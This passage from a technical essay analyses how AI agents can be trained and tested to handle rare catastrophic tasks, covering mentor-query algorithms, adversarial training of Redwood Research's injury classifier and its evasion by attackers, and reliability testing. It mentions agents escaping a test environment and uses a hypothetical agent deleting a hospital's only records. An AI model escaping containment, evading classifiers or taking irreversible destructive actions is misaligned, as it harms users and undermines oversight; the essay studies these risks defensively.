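where τ is the tolerance for risk, a very small number. The learner first has an exploration phase, in which catastrophic choices do no damage because they happen in simulation or because people only evaluate them. It then has to commit to one policy for deployment.

If the learner explores with ordinary tasks, the number of steps it needs to come within ε of the best policy, with probability 1 − δ, is of order

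K(b + 1/τ)² ln(1/δ)/ε².

The 1/τ is there because a single catastrophe can change the payoff by that much, and ordinary tasks rarely show whether one will happen.

Taylor's idea is to draw tasks from a guess at where each policy would cause catastrophes. The true version of that distribution gives each task a probability proportional to its frequency times its risk under the policy. The guess has to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives every task at least 1/a of the true probability, for some known number a. The learner corrects for the change of distribution with importance weights. It also caps the penalty for risk at a(ε + b), since a policy that dangerous has no chance of being best and the learner needn't measure exactly how dangerous it is. The number of steps falls to the order of

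K(b + a(ε + b))² ln(1/δ)/ε².

The second formula does not depend on the tolerance τ. With ten policies, b = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 1% and τ of one in a million, the first formula gives about 5 × 10^15 steps, ignoring constants. The second gives about 660,000 if a = 10 and 57 million if a = 100. Both formulas square the payoff range, so the saving is the square of the ratio of the two ranges, although the post describes it as the ratio itself. In the comments, the people behind the result say that the dependence on a² is almost certainly unnecessary.

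The conditions are hard to meet. The guess must contain a grain of truth for every policy and every task. If a policy would pay the wrong supplier and the guess gives that zero probability, no value of a is large enough. At least one policy must carry no risk. Exploration must also be harmless, and the post notes that this fails if the system can escape its simulation, as OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026.

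*Online Learning 3* drops the separate exploration phase and lets an adversary choose the tasks. At each step the learner decides whether to explore or to act for real. Both its regret and its number of exploration steps are of order T^(5/6) over T steps, so over a million tasks it would explore about 100,000 times, ignoring constants. The learner needs advance estimates of how often to check for catastrophes. These estimates must never be too low, and their total must not be much too high. The learner still needs a risk-free option, and the post points out that a self-driving car can't always stay safe by doing nothing.

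### Why reweighting cannot replace missing labels

A developer who has already collected the data may hope to compensate for its flaws by changing the training objective. Group-robust preference optimisation sorts comparisons into groups and minimises the loss on the group where it is highest, rather than the average loss. A worst-fraction objective needs no groups and minimises the average loss over, for instance, the 1% of comparisons with the highest loss.

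These objectives help when the labels exist but the average gives them too little weight. If 500 of 50,000 comparisons are about medication, a small model may fit them badly to fit the rest slightly better, and a group-robust objective prevents this. The benefit shrinks for a large network that already fits every comparison, because little loss is left to redistribute.

Both objectives multiply losses on comparisons that people have made, so a kind of task with no comparisons contributes no loss, even with a weight of a million. There is a 61% chance that the company's data contain no comparisons on dangerous tasks. A worst-fraction objective set to 0.001%, the share of tasks that are dangerous, would cover half of one comparison out of 50,000. If the data contain a single dangerous task, a heavy weight forces the model to fit one person's answer, which has a 25% chance of being wrong if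 people are right 75% of the time.

Raters' mistakes also produce high losses once a model has learned the usual pattern. If 5% of the company's answers are wrong, its data contain 2,500 mistakes, and the 1% of comparisons with the highest losses could all be mistakes. A developer can go further and assume the worst possible answer on every unlabelled task. The model then learns to avoid those tasks or to choose actions that are tolerable whatever the true answer is. This may prevent a disaster, but the model still doesn't learn what people want.

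### Asking where the model is uncertain

Active selection picks the cases where people's answers should teach the model most. One common measure is entropy, which reflects how uncertain the model is about how to respond to a prompt. The model writes several responses, and entropy is high if it gives each of them a low probability. According to *CoAct* (2026), one version first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, then selects the response pairs whose order the model is least sure of and has people compare them.

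Asking about the tasks the model is unsure of works well when those are the tasks it gets wrong. In the earlier risk-line example, the model is unsure only about tasks near the line, and asking about them quickly shows where the line is. If there is a single unexplained exception, the model is as confident about it as about everything else.

Similarly, if the company's agent has only seen files with backups, it may be more than 99% confident that people prefer deletion to asking first. When it encounters the only copy of a hospital's records, it is likely to propose the same deletion every time, so entropy is low as well. Uncertainty-based selection would rank this task near the bottom.

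*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) compared active selection with random selection in online direct preference optimisation, where the model trains on comparisons of its own latest responses. Its active method also starts with high-entropy prompts, but then keeps the response pairs with the widest gap between the model's implied scores. This could expose a confident mistake, but only on prompts that pass the entropy filter. The paper tested models of up to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction-following, using reward models and GPT-5 models in place of human judges.

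Active selection barely improved win rates over random selection and took about 20 times as long per update. It did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. On the harmlessness task with one of the judges, that model lost an average of 9.6 points on general benchmarks under random selection, because some training runs collapsed, but lost nothing under active selection. These results are all averages, so they can't show whether either method finds rare dangerous tasks.

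Other results are more favourable. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) found that random selection needed 33% to 100% more data than the best selection methods to reach the same accuracy. That experiment used machine-generated training examples rather than human preferences. Even there, selection at best halved the data needed, while the probe in the table above makes dangerous tasks 43 times more common among the tasks people read.

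Some developers combine selection with AI labels. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes a method in which people answer a limited number of selected comparisons and an AI model labels the rest. It also describes an earlier system that predicts how well reward models would perform with different mixtures of human and AI labels, then picks a mixture. If the system predicts average performance, a type of task that makes up one in 1,000 barely affects its choice. An AI model then labels any dangerous task that people don't receive, and that model may be confidently wrong in the same way as the system being trained.

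### Making up dangerous tasks

The company can write its own dangerous tasks instead of screening 230,000 real ones to get 230 answers. Staff might describe a request to free up disk space when one file has no backup, have a language model produce hundreds of variations, and ask people how the agent should respond. If the company also builds a simulated hospital archive, raters can see what a deletion would destroy, which may make their answers more accurate.

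To train their probes, McKenzie and colleagues first asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, but the results relied too much on particular words. They then had it invent situations and write each one up in different tones, lengths and languages. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could classify by telltale words such as "minor" or "trivial". Probes trained only on the resulting data did well on real medical notes and chat conversations. Adding 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved them significantly, so even a few real cases are worth finding.

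People who invent dangerous tasks tend to make the danger visible, while in a real request the only sign may be a missing entry in a backup log. An agent trained on invented tasks could learn to be careful when a request mentions hospitals but still delete unique files when it doesn't. Invented tasks also leave out dangers that nobody has thought of. If half the training tasks are dangerous, the agent could become too cautious, which importance weights or a larger share of ordinary tasks can correct.

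### Searching for failures

In adversarial search, people or programs look for tasks on which the current model fails. Developers add these tasks to the training data with correct labels, retrain the model, and repeat the search. Paul Christiano discussed a version of this in *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016), but warned that it had serious problems and probably couldn't work on its own. He later proposed the best-documented early experiment, which the AI safety group Redwood Research carried out and described in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022).

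They chose a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model continued short excerpts from fan fiction by one sentence, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation that injured a character. Contractors labelled 166,210 examples for the first classifier, of which about 10% contained injuries. The team then attacked it in three rounds:

- Contractors wrote examples by hand that contained injuries but received a low injury score, which produced 1,492 training examples.
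- GPT-3 paraphrased successful attacks. The team kept paraphrases that the classifier accepted, had people label them, and added 12,514 examples.
- Contractors rewrote examples with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. This added 4,904 examples.

After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the attacks so far. They removed as many ordinary examples as they added attacks, so that any improvement would come from the kind of data rather than the amount. They also set a very strict threshold, which blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations without noticeably reducing the quality of the stories.

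The final classifier was harder to fool. Contractors took an average of 26 minutes to find a failure with the tool, up from 13 for the original classifier, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. But on 100,033 fresh examples that the team hadn't selected for injuries, the first and last classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injuries, and one intermediate version missed three. Adversarial training hadn't damaged ordinary performance, but there was no sign of improvement either.

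Even so, search was an efficient way to find failures. Two misses in 100,033 examples is about one in 50,000, so a person reading random examples at ten seconds each would take about 140 hours to find one. But the failures found by search weren't equivalent to those found by random reading, because contractors mostly submitted borderline cases, such as a remark implying that someone had been injured the day before.

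Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published in September 2022, said that the tone of the original announcement had been too positive. Using the tool, one researcher took only about 40 minutes to write a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, and the final classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury. The classifier had also largely failed to learn from the attacks. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it still classified more than 99% of the tool-assisted examples in its validation set as safe, although most contained injuries.

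Redwood Research suspected that much of the classifier's apparent improvement came from recognising the style of the attacks rather than the injuries. The team recommended paying contractors for the most blatant failures instead of borderline ones, and retraining after many small batches so that attackers would have to keep finding new methods. They also wanted tasks on which only a capable model could cause a catastrophe, since their classifier often failed because it didn't understand the story. They didn't consider the project a fair test of whether adversarial training can work.

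The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because its classifier had only 304 million parameters. In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues used a model more than 200 times larger to study the related problem of recognising high-stakes conversations. They also hand-wrote roughly 100 adversarial cases, including dangerous requests disguised as jokes, to look for weaknesses in their probes.

The injury classifier caught 99.9% of injuries in ordinary examples but also flagged about 25% of harmless ones. The best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and flagged 1% of the others. If a dangerous kind of task makes up one task in 1,000, people would have to read about 57,000 flagged tasks to give 230 useful answers at the classifier's rates, and 5,600 at the probe's. The probe is the better choice if it misses dangerous tasks at random. If the 57% it misses include whole kinds of danger, the extra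 51,000 tasks may be worth reading.

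## Letting the system ask for help when a task is unfamiliar

Flags, sampling and adversarial search all collect answers about dangerous tasks before release, so they can miss a danger nobody has thought of. An agent that can ask a mentor during deployment needs answers only about the tasks that arise. The company's agent will meet about ten dangerous tasks among its million, so about ten well-timed questions could prevent all the damage, even if no developer had foreseen those tasks. The hard part is for the agent to recognise when its judgement is unreliable without also asking about nearly every other task.

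### Allowing no mistakes but counting the questions

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, describe a strict version of this idea. Tasks can arrive in any order, even one that an adversary picks. On each task, the learner either answers or admits that it doesn't know, and after an admission it sees the correct answer. A run fails if any answer is off by more than ε, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The learner must also keep its admissions below a fixed number, however long the run lasts.

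This is a worst-case guarantee, since it covers rare tasks on the same terms as common ones. How often the learner has to ask for help depends on the class of rules. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a second patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner has to predict fights from the list of people present, without knowing who these two are. With 20 patrons there are about a million possible groups, so a learner that memorises the answer for each group could need a million answers. A better learner keeps every rule that fits the answers so far, predicts only when they all agree, and otherwise admits that it doesn't know. It makes fewer than 380 such admissions, because there are only 380 ways to assign the two roles and the answer it gets after each admission rules out at least one of those ways.

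For the risk line described earlier, this method asks few questions if tasks arrive at random. The learner asks only about tasks that fall between the riskiest one people wanted help with and the safest one they wanted refused. Over a million random tasks, that happens fewer than 30 times on average. An adversary who presented the tasks in order of risk could force a million questions. If a single unexplained exception is possible, even random arrival doesn't help, because the learner must ask about every task it hasn't seen before. If there are a million equally likely tasks and none turns out to be an exception, a million random draws lead to about 632,000 questions.

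When the right answer is a weighted sum of d features and the mentor gives exact values, d questions are enough. The learner answers only if the new task's features are a linear combination of the features of tasks it has already asked about, since the earlier answers then determine the new one, whatever the weights are. This could protect the hospital's records. Suppose one feature is 1 for the only copy of a file and was 0 for every earlier file. No combination of the earlier files' features can produce that 1, so the agent asks. The method needs far more questions when the mentor's answers are noisy. The bound that Li and colleagues cite for this case is of order d³/ε⁴, which for ten features and ε = 0.1 is ten million questions instead of ten, ignoring constants and logarithms.

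Some simple rules also take many admissions of uncertainty to learn without mistakes. Suppose an agent may act only if certain conditions hold, but it doesn't know which of n possible conditions those are. A learner that must never make a mistake may have to admit that it is unsure on the order of 2^(n/2) times, or about a million times for 40 conditions. A learner that instead refuses whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, or 41, and all of them are needless refusals. Where such refusals do little harm, a developer can tolerate them and forbid only the mistake of acting when the rule doesn't allow it.

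*Reliable prediction* considers using this kind of learning to predict human answers, with people supplying new training data wherever a prediction would be unreliable. It also notes that a learner that picks its own questions may ask about strange cases, though this is less of a problem when the questions come from real tasks.

All these guarantees assume that the true rule belongs to the class. If every rule in the class allows deleting old files, the rules will all agree that the hospital's records can be deleted, and the agent will delete them without asking.

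### Abstaining when the tasks have changed

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, accept a small rate of mistakes and get a guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension. Their learner receives n labelled tasks from one distribution, P, and n unlabelled tasks from another, Q, which can be anything at all. It may abstain on any task. With probability at least 1 − δ, it abstains on at most a fraction ε* of tasks from P, and answers wrongly on at most 2ε* of tasks from Q, where

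ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

and d is the VC dimension.

The algorithm first fits a rule h to the labelled tasks. It then looks for another rule in the class that agrees with h on all the labelled tasks but disagrees with it on many of the unlabelled ones. It abstains wherever the two rules disagree, then repeats the search on the remaining tasks until no such rule disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε* of the unlabelled tasks. The true rule is always among the candidates, so the search can't stop while h is still wrong on more than that fraction.

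Unlike the coverage coefficient, this result limits the error even when Q contains tasks that never arise under P, but the learner may abstain on any share of Q. If Q has nothing in common with P, abstaining on everything may be the only safe choice.

The company could use ordinary traffic as P and a collection of invented dangerous tasks as Q, without asking anyone to judge the invented ones. With 50,000 tasks of each type, δ = 1% and a class with a VC dimension of 1, the agent would be wrong on at most 8.8% of dangerous tasks and would abstain on at most 4.4% of ordinary ones. If abstaining means asking the mentor, the agent would ask about up to 44,000 ordinary tasks in a deployment of a million tasks. Reducing the error on dangerous tasks to 1% would take more than five million tasks of each type. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, the formula gives no useful limit with 50,000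 tasks of each type.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some classes need on the order of d/ε² labelled tasks, compared with about d/ε when P and Q are the same. When noise makes even the best rule in the class wrong on a fraction η of tasks, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions below the order of √η, which is 10% when η is 1%.

The system needs the unlabelled tasks because without them an adversary could find one mistake and repeat it in every test. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system that learned to read lung scans before 2019. Each scan of a COVID patient might look normal enough on its own, but a dense cluster of similar new scans would be suspicious. A company can look for such clusters in a day's traffic, but an agent that must act on the first unusual request has no cluster to examine. The bound on Q is also an average, so it doesn't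 rule out failure on a rare kind of task within Q.

### Multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) measure success over a whole deployment instead. At each of T steps, the agent sees an input, then either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout. An agent whose payoff is 99.9999% at every step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over a million steps.

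Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's on the same inputs. In the low-stakes setting, total regret could grow with T as long as the average shrank. Here the total has to approach zero as T grows. The number of questions must also be sublinear, meaning the share of steps on which the agent asks approaches zero.

The agent never observes its payoffs, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's actions, so developers don't have to estimate the harm each task could do, which they had to do when sampling by stakes.

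To say anything about inputs it hasn't asked about, the agent needs some link between inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation. If m(x) is the mentor's action on input x, then for any two inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

Copying what the mentor did in a similar case adds little risk. The limit on the added risk grows in proportion to the distance between the two cases, at a rate set by the constant L. Each input is a list of n numbers that describe the agent's situation, so n is the number of dimensions.

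### Why asking occasionally is not enough

Local generalisation alone doesn't make the problem solvable. Plaut and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret of any algorithm that asks a sublinear number of questions tends to 1 as T grows. This means the agent can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe even when the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof places the inputs at random on a line from 0 to 1 and divides the line into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges. Because both actions are safe at every boundary, either can be the right one in the next section without breaking the assumption, so an answer about one section gives no information about any other.

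The number of sections has to be larger than the number of questions, or the agent could ask about every section. It also has to be smaller than the number of steps, because otherwise the sections are so narrow that a wrong action carries almost no risk.

With a million steps, 10,000 questions, 100,000 sections and L = 1, the agent asks no question in at least 90,000 sections and can only guess there. It guesses wrong about 450,000 times, each time with an average catastrophe risk of 2.5 in a million. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 32%, compared with 100% for the mentor. With 100 million steps, the same 10,000 questions and a million sections, the agent's chance falls to about four in a million.

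The difficulty in this proof comes from the mentor's policy, which can switch freely from one section to the next. As T grows, the VC dimension of the possible policies grows without limit. The adversary doesn't control which inputs arrive, and the result holds even if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

### An algorithm that asks about unfamiliar tasks

The positive theorem restricts the mentor's policy to a known class that is learnable when catastrophes are impossible. In one version, the class has finite VC dimension and the inputs are spread out enough that no small region receives too large a share of them. In the other, an adversary can choose every input, but the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner.

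The algorithm has two parts:

1. It gives every candidate policy a weight and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. At random steps, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of the policies that disagree with the answer. This is a version of Hedge, a standard online learning method, and it keeps the number of wrong actions small.
2. Before it acts, it looks for an earlier input that is close to the present one and on which the mentor took the action it is now proposing. If there is none, it asks. This limits how dangerous any wrong action can be.

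The second part compares actions as well as inputs. If the policy proposes a deletion and the mentor's only answer on a similar task was to check for a copy first, the agent asks the mentor for help, even though the situation looks familiar.

For two possible actions, the expected regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the expected number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms and other factors. Over a million steps, with L = 1 and all constants and logarithms dropped, the formulas give these values:

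| Dimensions n | Questions | Wrong actions | Greatest distance that counts as similar | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 370,000 | 7 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 997,000 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The regret is the number of wrong actions times the risk of each one. In one dimension, the agent takes about 100 wrong actions, and each has at most a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. In ten dimensions, it takes only about two, but each may have a 27% chance of causing one. To keep the number of questions below the number of steps, the algorithm has to treat inputs that are far apart as similar.

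These figures are optimistic because they omit the regret bound's factor of log T, which is about 14 for a million steps. Including it raises the figure for one dimension to 0.14 and makes the bound useless for three. The bound also grows in proportion to L and to the dimension of the policy class. In ten dimensions, reducing the regret to 0.01 takes 10^42 steps under the simplified formula.

Plaut and colleagues describe the agent as becoming self-sufficient, by which they mean that it asks for help less often in longer deployments, not as a given deployment goes on. In a one-dimensional deployment of a million steps, the algorithm asks a random question with probability 10% at every step, including the last. If the developers plan for a billion steps instead, the probability is about 3%.

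The theorem is still an important advance on an average-case guarantee because it limits the total chance of catastrophe over the deployment and doesn't need any dangerous tasks in the training data. The algorithm asks for help with an unfamiliar task regardless of whether that task arises once in ten steps or once in a million.

### What happens without local generalisation

Learnable policies are not enough on their own either. Plaut and colleagues consider a mentor who takes one action inside a single interval of the line and the other action everywhere else. This class of policies has a VC dimension of 2, and the inputs are random. They drop the assumption of local generalisation, so that any departure from the mentor's action causes a catastrophe. Every algorithm that asks a sublinear number of questions again has a worst-case regret that tends to 1.

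The proof hides the interval in one of many equal sections. With 10,000 questions and 100,000 sections, the agent has at most a 10% chance of finding it. A million random inputs will almost certainly include some from the hidden section. If the agent hasn't found the interval, it will be wrong there, unless it has already been wrong elsewhere by guessing the interval's location. Its chance of causing a catastrophe is therefore about 90%. Yet, as in the single-exception example, an average-case guarantee is easy to meet.

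The company's agent will ask for help before deleting the hospital's records only if they look different to it from an ordinary old file. Suppose the agent compares tasks by the wording of the request. "Free up some disk space" reads the same whether or not a copy exists, so the agent treats the task as familiar and deletes the file. If deletion is perfectly safe in one case and certain to be catastrophic in the other, local generalisation requires the two tasks to be at least 1/L apart. Placing them 0.0001 apart would make L at least 10,000 and raise the regret bound for one dimension from 0.01 to 100.

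The algorithm doesn't need to know L or how to construct a good description of each situation. It does need a correct measure of the distance to the nearest answered task, so the assumption can hold only if whoever supplies that measure has made it account for whether a copy exists.

### When actions change what happens next

The first model compares the agent with the mentor on the same inputs, but in practice the agent's actions affect its later tasks. If the agent deletes a backup log that the mentor would have kept, every later decision about backups is harder than it would have been with the log.

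*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025, since revised) extends the theory to such cases. The agent and the mentor start from the same state and follow separate paths, with no resets and possibly infinitely many states. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and regret is the difference between their expected totals. The agent now has to do useful work as well as avoid disasters.

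No agent can guarantee good results in this setting without outside help. The paper illustrates this with two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that tries one to find out where it leads may never recover. A mentor who knows where each action leads can solve the problem by answering one question.

The proof splits the regret into a part from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the states the agent reaches, and a part from reaching worse states. Local generalisation now also applies to what happens after an action, so copying the mentor's action from a similar state leads to similar results. If the agent's path has only a small chance of departing from the mentor's, the second part is at most that chance times T, the most reward the agent could lose. An algorithm that avoids catastrophe in the first model therefore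 also earns nearly as much as the mentor in the second.

Regret and the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Over a million steps, with the same simplifications as before, each is about 32,000 in one dimension, so the agent loses about 3% of the largest possible reward and asks for help on about 3% of steps. In ten dimensions, both figures are about 53%.

The later paper also restates the result on avoiding catastrophe, with a different balance between questions and risk. In one dimension, the agent asks about 32,000 questions instead of 100,000, and the regret term rises from 0.01 to 0.03. The later paper measures regret slightly differently, using the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, but this matters little at such small values if the mentor is nearly always safe.

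In the later paper, Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It requires a lot of computation, needs to observe the whole state, and asks for help on nearly every step in high dimensions. They suggest that an initial dataset could greatly reduce how often it needs to ask. The company's 50,000 comparisons might do this, though only for tasks that resemble the ones people judged.

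### Bayesian agents that ask for help

An agent can also decide when to ask by keeping a list of possible worlds and a probability for each. Suppose it gives 99% to a world in which people always want old files deleted, and 1% to a world in which they want this only if a copy exists. After it deletes thousands of files that have copies, the probabilities are still 99% and 1%, because people would give the same answers in both worlds. When it meets a file without a copy, it therefore still gives a 1% chance that deleting the file would be a disaster. If the disaster would do a million units of harm and asking a question does one, asking is clearly worthwhile.

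This agent needs no measure of similarity, because the possible worlds determine which tasks are connected. It can also remain uncertain however much ordinary data it sees. But it must start by giving the relevant worlds some probability. If it gave the second world a probability of zero, no task would lead it to ask for help. Updating the probabilities can also take far too much computation for realistic sets of worlds. Plaut and colleagues avoid the Bayesian approach for these two reasons, although they think it would be premature to abandon it.

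*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) and *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) both use Bayesian agents. According to Plaut and colleagues, work like Cohen and Hutter's mostly concerns safety, and its reward guarantees start from whatever state the agent has reached. By that standard, an agent that had already destroyed the records could still count as successful if it did well from then on.

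They describe Kosoy's result as closer to their own, since it limits the reward lost to irreversible mistakes. It assumes finitely many states and possible worlds, and its regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states, but the guarantee does not weaken steeply as dimensions are added. Kosoy's agent can also do better than its mentor, eventually earning the best possible reward, if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The agents in the two papers by Plaut and colleagues are only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor.

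### Whether the mentor is good enough

A guarantee of doing nearly as well as the mentor gives little protection if the mentor is careless. Suppose a member of staff wrongly approves 1% of dangerous deletions. Even if the agent asks about all ten of the company's dangerous tasks, there is about a 10% chance of at least one disaster. If staff are right only 75% of the time, as in the earlier example of noisy comparisons, the chance is 94%. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

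The mentor also has to answer before the agent must act. A request to delete files can usually wait a day, but the backup driver of an autonomous car may have only seconds to respond. The number of questions matters too. If a thousand copies of the agent each make one decision a minute and ask about 10% of them, they produce 100 questions a minute. *Skywork-Reward-V2* estimated that one comparison takes ten seconds to five minutes. At that rate, answering the questions would take between 17 and 500 people working without a break. Staff under that pressure may stop reading the requests, so a system that asks too often can make its mentor unsafe.

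Even a careful and punctual mentor may not understand what the agent shows them. Someone who sees only a list of 300 old files can't tell which one has no copy. The request should therefore include the relevant facts, but an agent that doesn't know why a task is dangerous may not know which facts are relevant. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's on-call staff had a relevant warning and still gave the wrong answer.

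The theory also assumes the mentor has a fixed policy, with one action for each input, but real mentors change shifts, disagree with one another and get tired. The company could ask three people about each serious case, but that would triple the work and wouldn't help if all three lacked the same fact about the file.

### Whether the similarity measure notices danger

The similarity measure is probably the weakest assumption. Plaut and colleagues compare it to a perfect detector of inputs unlike the training data, and they call building one a major open problem. In their X-ray example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure would have to place the two far apart. Someone would have to know about the jump to build that measure, or the system would have to learn it from data that include it.

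A language model's internal activity is a natural way to represent tasks, but it has thousands of dimensions. In the table above, an agent that represents tasks in 1,000 dimensions asks for help on 99.7% of steps and still has a regret of 0.99. An agent may do better on real tasks, which tend to cluster and may vary in only a few important ways. Using fewer dimensions makes the agent ask less often, but it can discard the detail that makes a task dangerous.

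In the algorithm, the rule for asking is separate from the policy, so an error in the policy doesn't by itself prevent a request for help. If the system instead uses the model's own activity to judge whether a task is unfamiliar, the rule and the policy may depend on the same internal representation and can fail together. A model that has never learned that it matters whether a copy exists may represent deleting a duplicate and deleting the only copy almost identically, in which case the system will classify the task as familiar and propose the wrong action without asking for help.

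The company could have the agent ask whenever a flag marks a task as high-stakes, even if the task is familiar. At the rates McKenzie and colleagues measured for the activation probe, the agent would ask about 10,000 questions over a million tasks, and the flag would catch about four of the ten dangerous ones. Using both rules would help with familiar tasks that are obviously serious and with unfamiliar tasks that don't look serious. A dangerous task that looks both familiar and harmless would pass both checks.

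Asking at random offers little protection against such a task. If the agent asks on a random 10% of tasks, there is a 90% chance that it acts on the first such task without asking. A fixed rule to ask before any permanent deletion would catch the task no matter what other tasks it resembles, as long as the agent can tell that the deletion is permanent.

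## Testing for failures too rare to appear in ordinary samples

Suppose the company has trained its agent on invented dangerous tasks and made it ask a mentor before any permanent deletion. The company still needs evidence that the agent handles dangerous tasks correctly. It can run the agent on test tasks and count the failures, but a test with no failures supports a weaker claim than people tend to assume.

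### What a clean test shows

If the agent fails on a share q of tasks, the chance that n independent test tasks contain no failure is (1 − q)^n. This falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, because ln 20 is close to 3. A test with no failures therefore gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

Suppose the agent completes 50,000 random tasks without a failure. The limit is then six failures per 100,000 tasks, or 60 over the million tasks of the deployment. Only about ten of the million tasks will be dangerous, so the agent could fail on all ten and stay well within the limit. An agent that always fails on dangerous tasks would pass this test 61% of the time, because that is the chance that the test contains none. To show with random tasks that the agent fails on at most 10% of dangerous ones,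 the company would need three million tasks without a failure.

Like a PAC bound, the limit holds only for the distribution that supplied the tasks.

### Why testing alone cannot certify very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft cause fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Such a strict limit makes sense because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

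They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer has no prior opinion about what the rate is. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

A system that has run for some time without a failure has an even chance of running that long again without one. For an even chance of a billion more hours without a failure, testers must first observe a billion such hours, which is about 114,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take 114 years.

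The same formula works with tasks in place of hours. After 50,000 tasks without a failure, the company's agent has about a 5% chance of completing a million more without one. Raising that chance to 95% takes 19 million tasks without a failure.

An observer with other reasons to trust the system can start from a stronger belief. In the simplest version of the formula, a belief equivalent to b failure-free hours adds b to t₀. Someone who starts with a belief equivalent to a million hours and tests for 1,000 ends with 1,001,000, so nearly all the confidence comes from the starting belief. A developer's record is rarely strong enough to justify such a belief. If a method has produced ten safe systems out of ten, an observer with no prior opinion about the method would estimate an 11/12 chance that the next one is safe.

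Fixing failures as they appear isn't enough to prevent rare ones either, because testing finds the frequent faults first. In one set of test records that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, almost twelve times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would rule that out. Retraining a neural network to fix a failure carries the same risk, since it can change behaviour on unrelated tasks.

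In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini deny that their earlier work set any fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt was now whether to trust the simulation and the "oracle", which decides whether each result is correct. An AI developer is in much the same position. It may be able to afford to run an agent on 19 million simulated tasks, but people can't judge that many results.

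### Testing each dangerous kind separately

A company that knows which kinds of task are dangerous can sample test tasks from each kind separately. The 3/n limit then applies to the failure rate on that kind, however rare the kind is in real traffic. For example, 300 trials of deleting the only copy of some data, with no failures, give an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate for that kind. Each of the company's ten dangerous kinds makes up one task in a million, so it would need about 300 million random draws to get 300 trials of one kind.

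Covering all ten kinds takes 3,000 trials, but each limit then has its own 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident in all ten limits at once, the company needs about 530 clean trials per kind.

Whether a 1% failure rate is low enough depends on the harm a failure would cause. With ten dangerous tasks in the deployment, a 1% failure rate means 0.1 expected disasters, or 100,000 units of expected harm, which is 10% of the deployment's value. Reducing the expected harm to 1% of that value requires a failure rate of at most 0.1%, and showing this takes about 3,000 trials without a failure for each kind of task.

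The company should report each kind separately. Thirty failures in 3,000 trials is an overall rate of 1%, but if all 30 are payments to the wrong supplier, and only 300 trials tested for that mistake, the failure rate in those trials is 10%. The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one request to free up disk space may provide little more evidence than one trial, because an agent that handles one of them correctly will probably handle the rest.

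This method assumes that the test tasks resemble real tasks of the same kind. It also covers only the kinds of task that someone has listed.

### Estimating risk from inside the network

Testing by kind and adversarial search both have to produce a task on which the agent fails. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes a way to estimate the probability of failure without finding one. The quantity of interest is

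P(C(M(x)) = 1) for a task x drawn from D,

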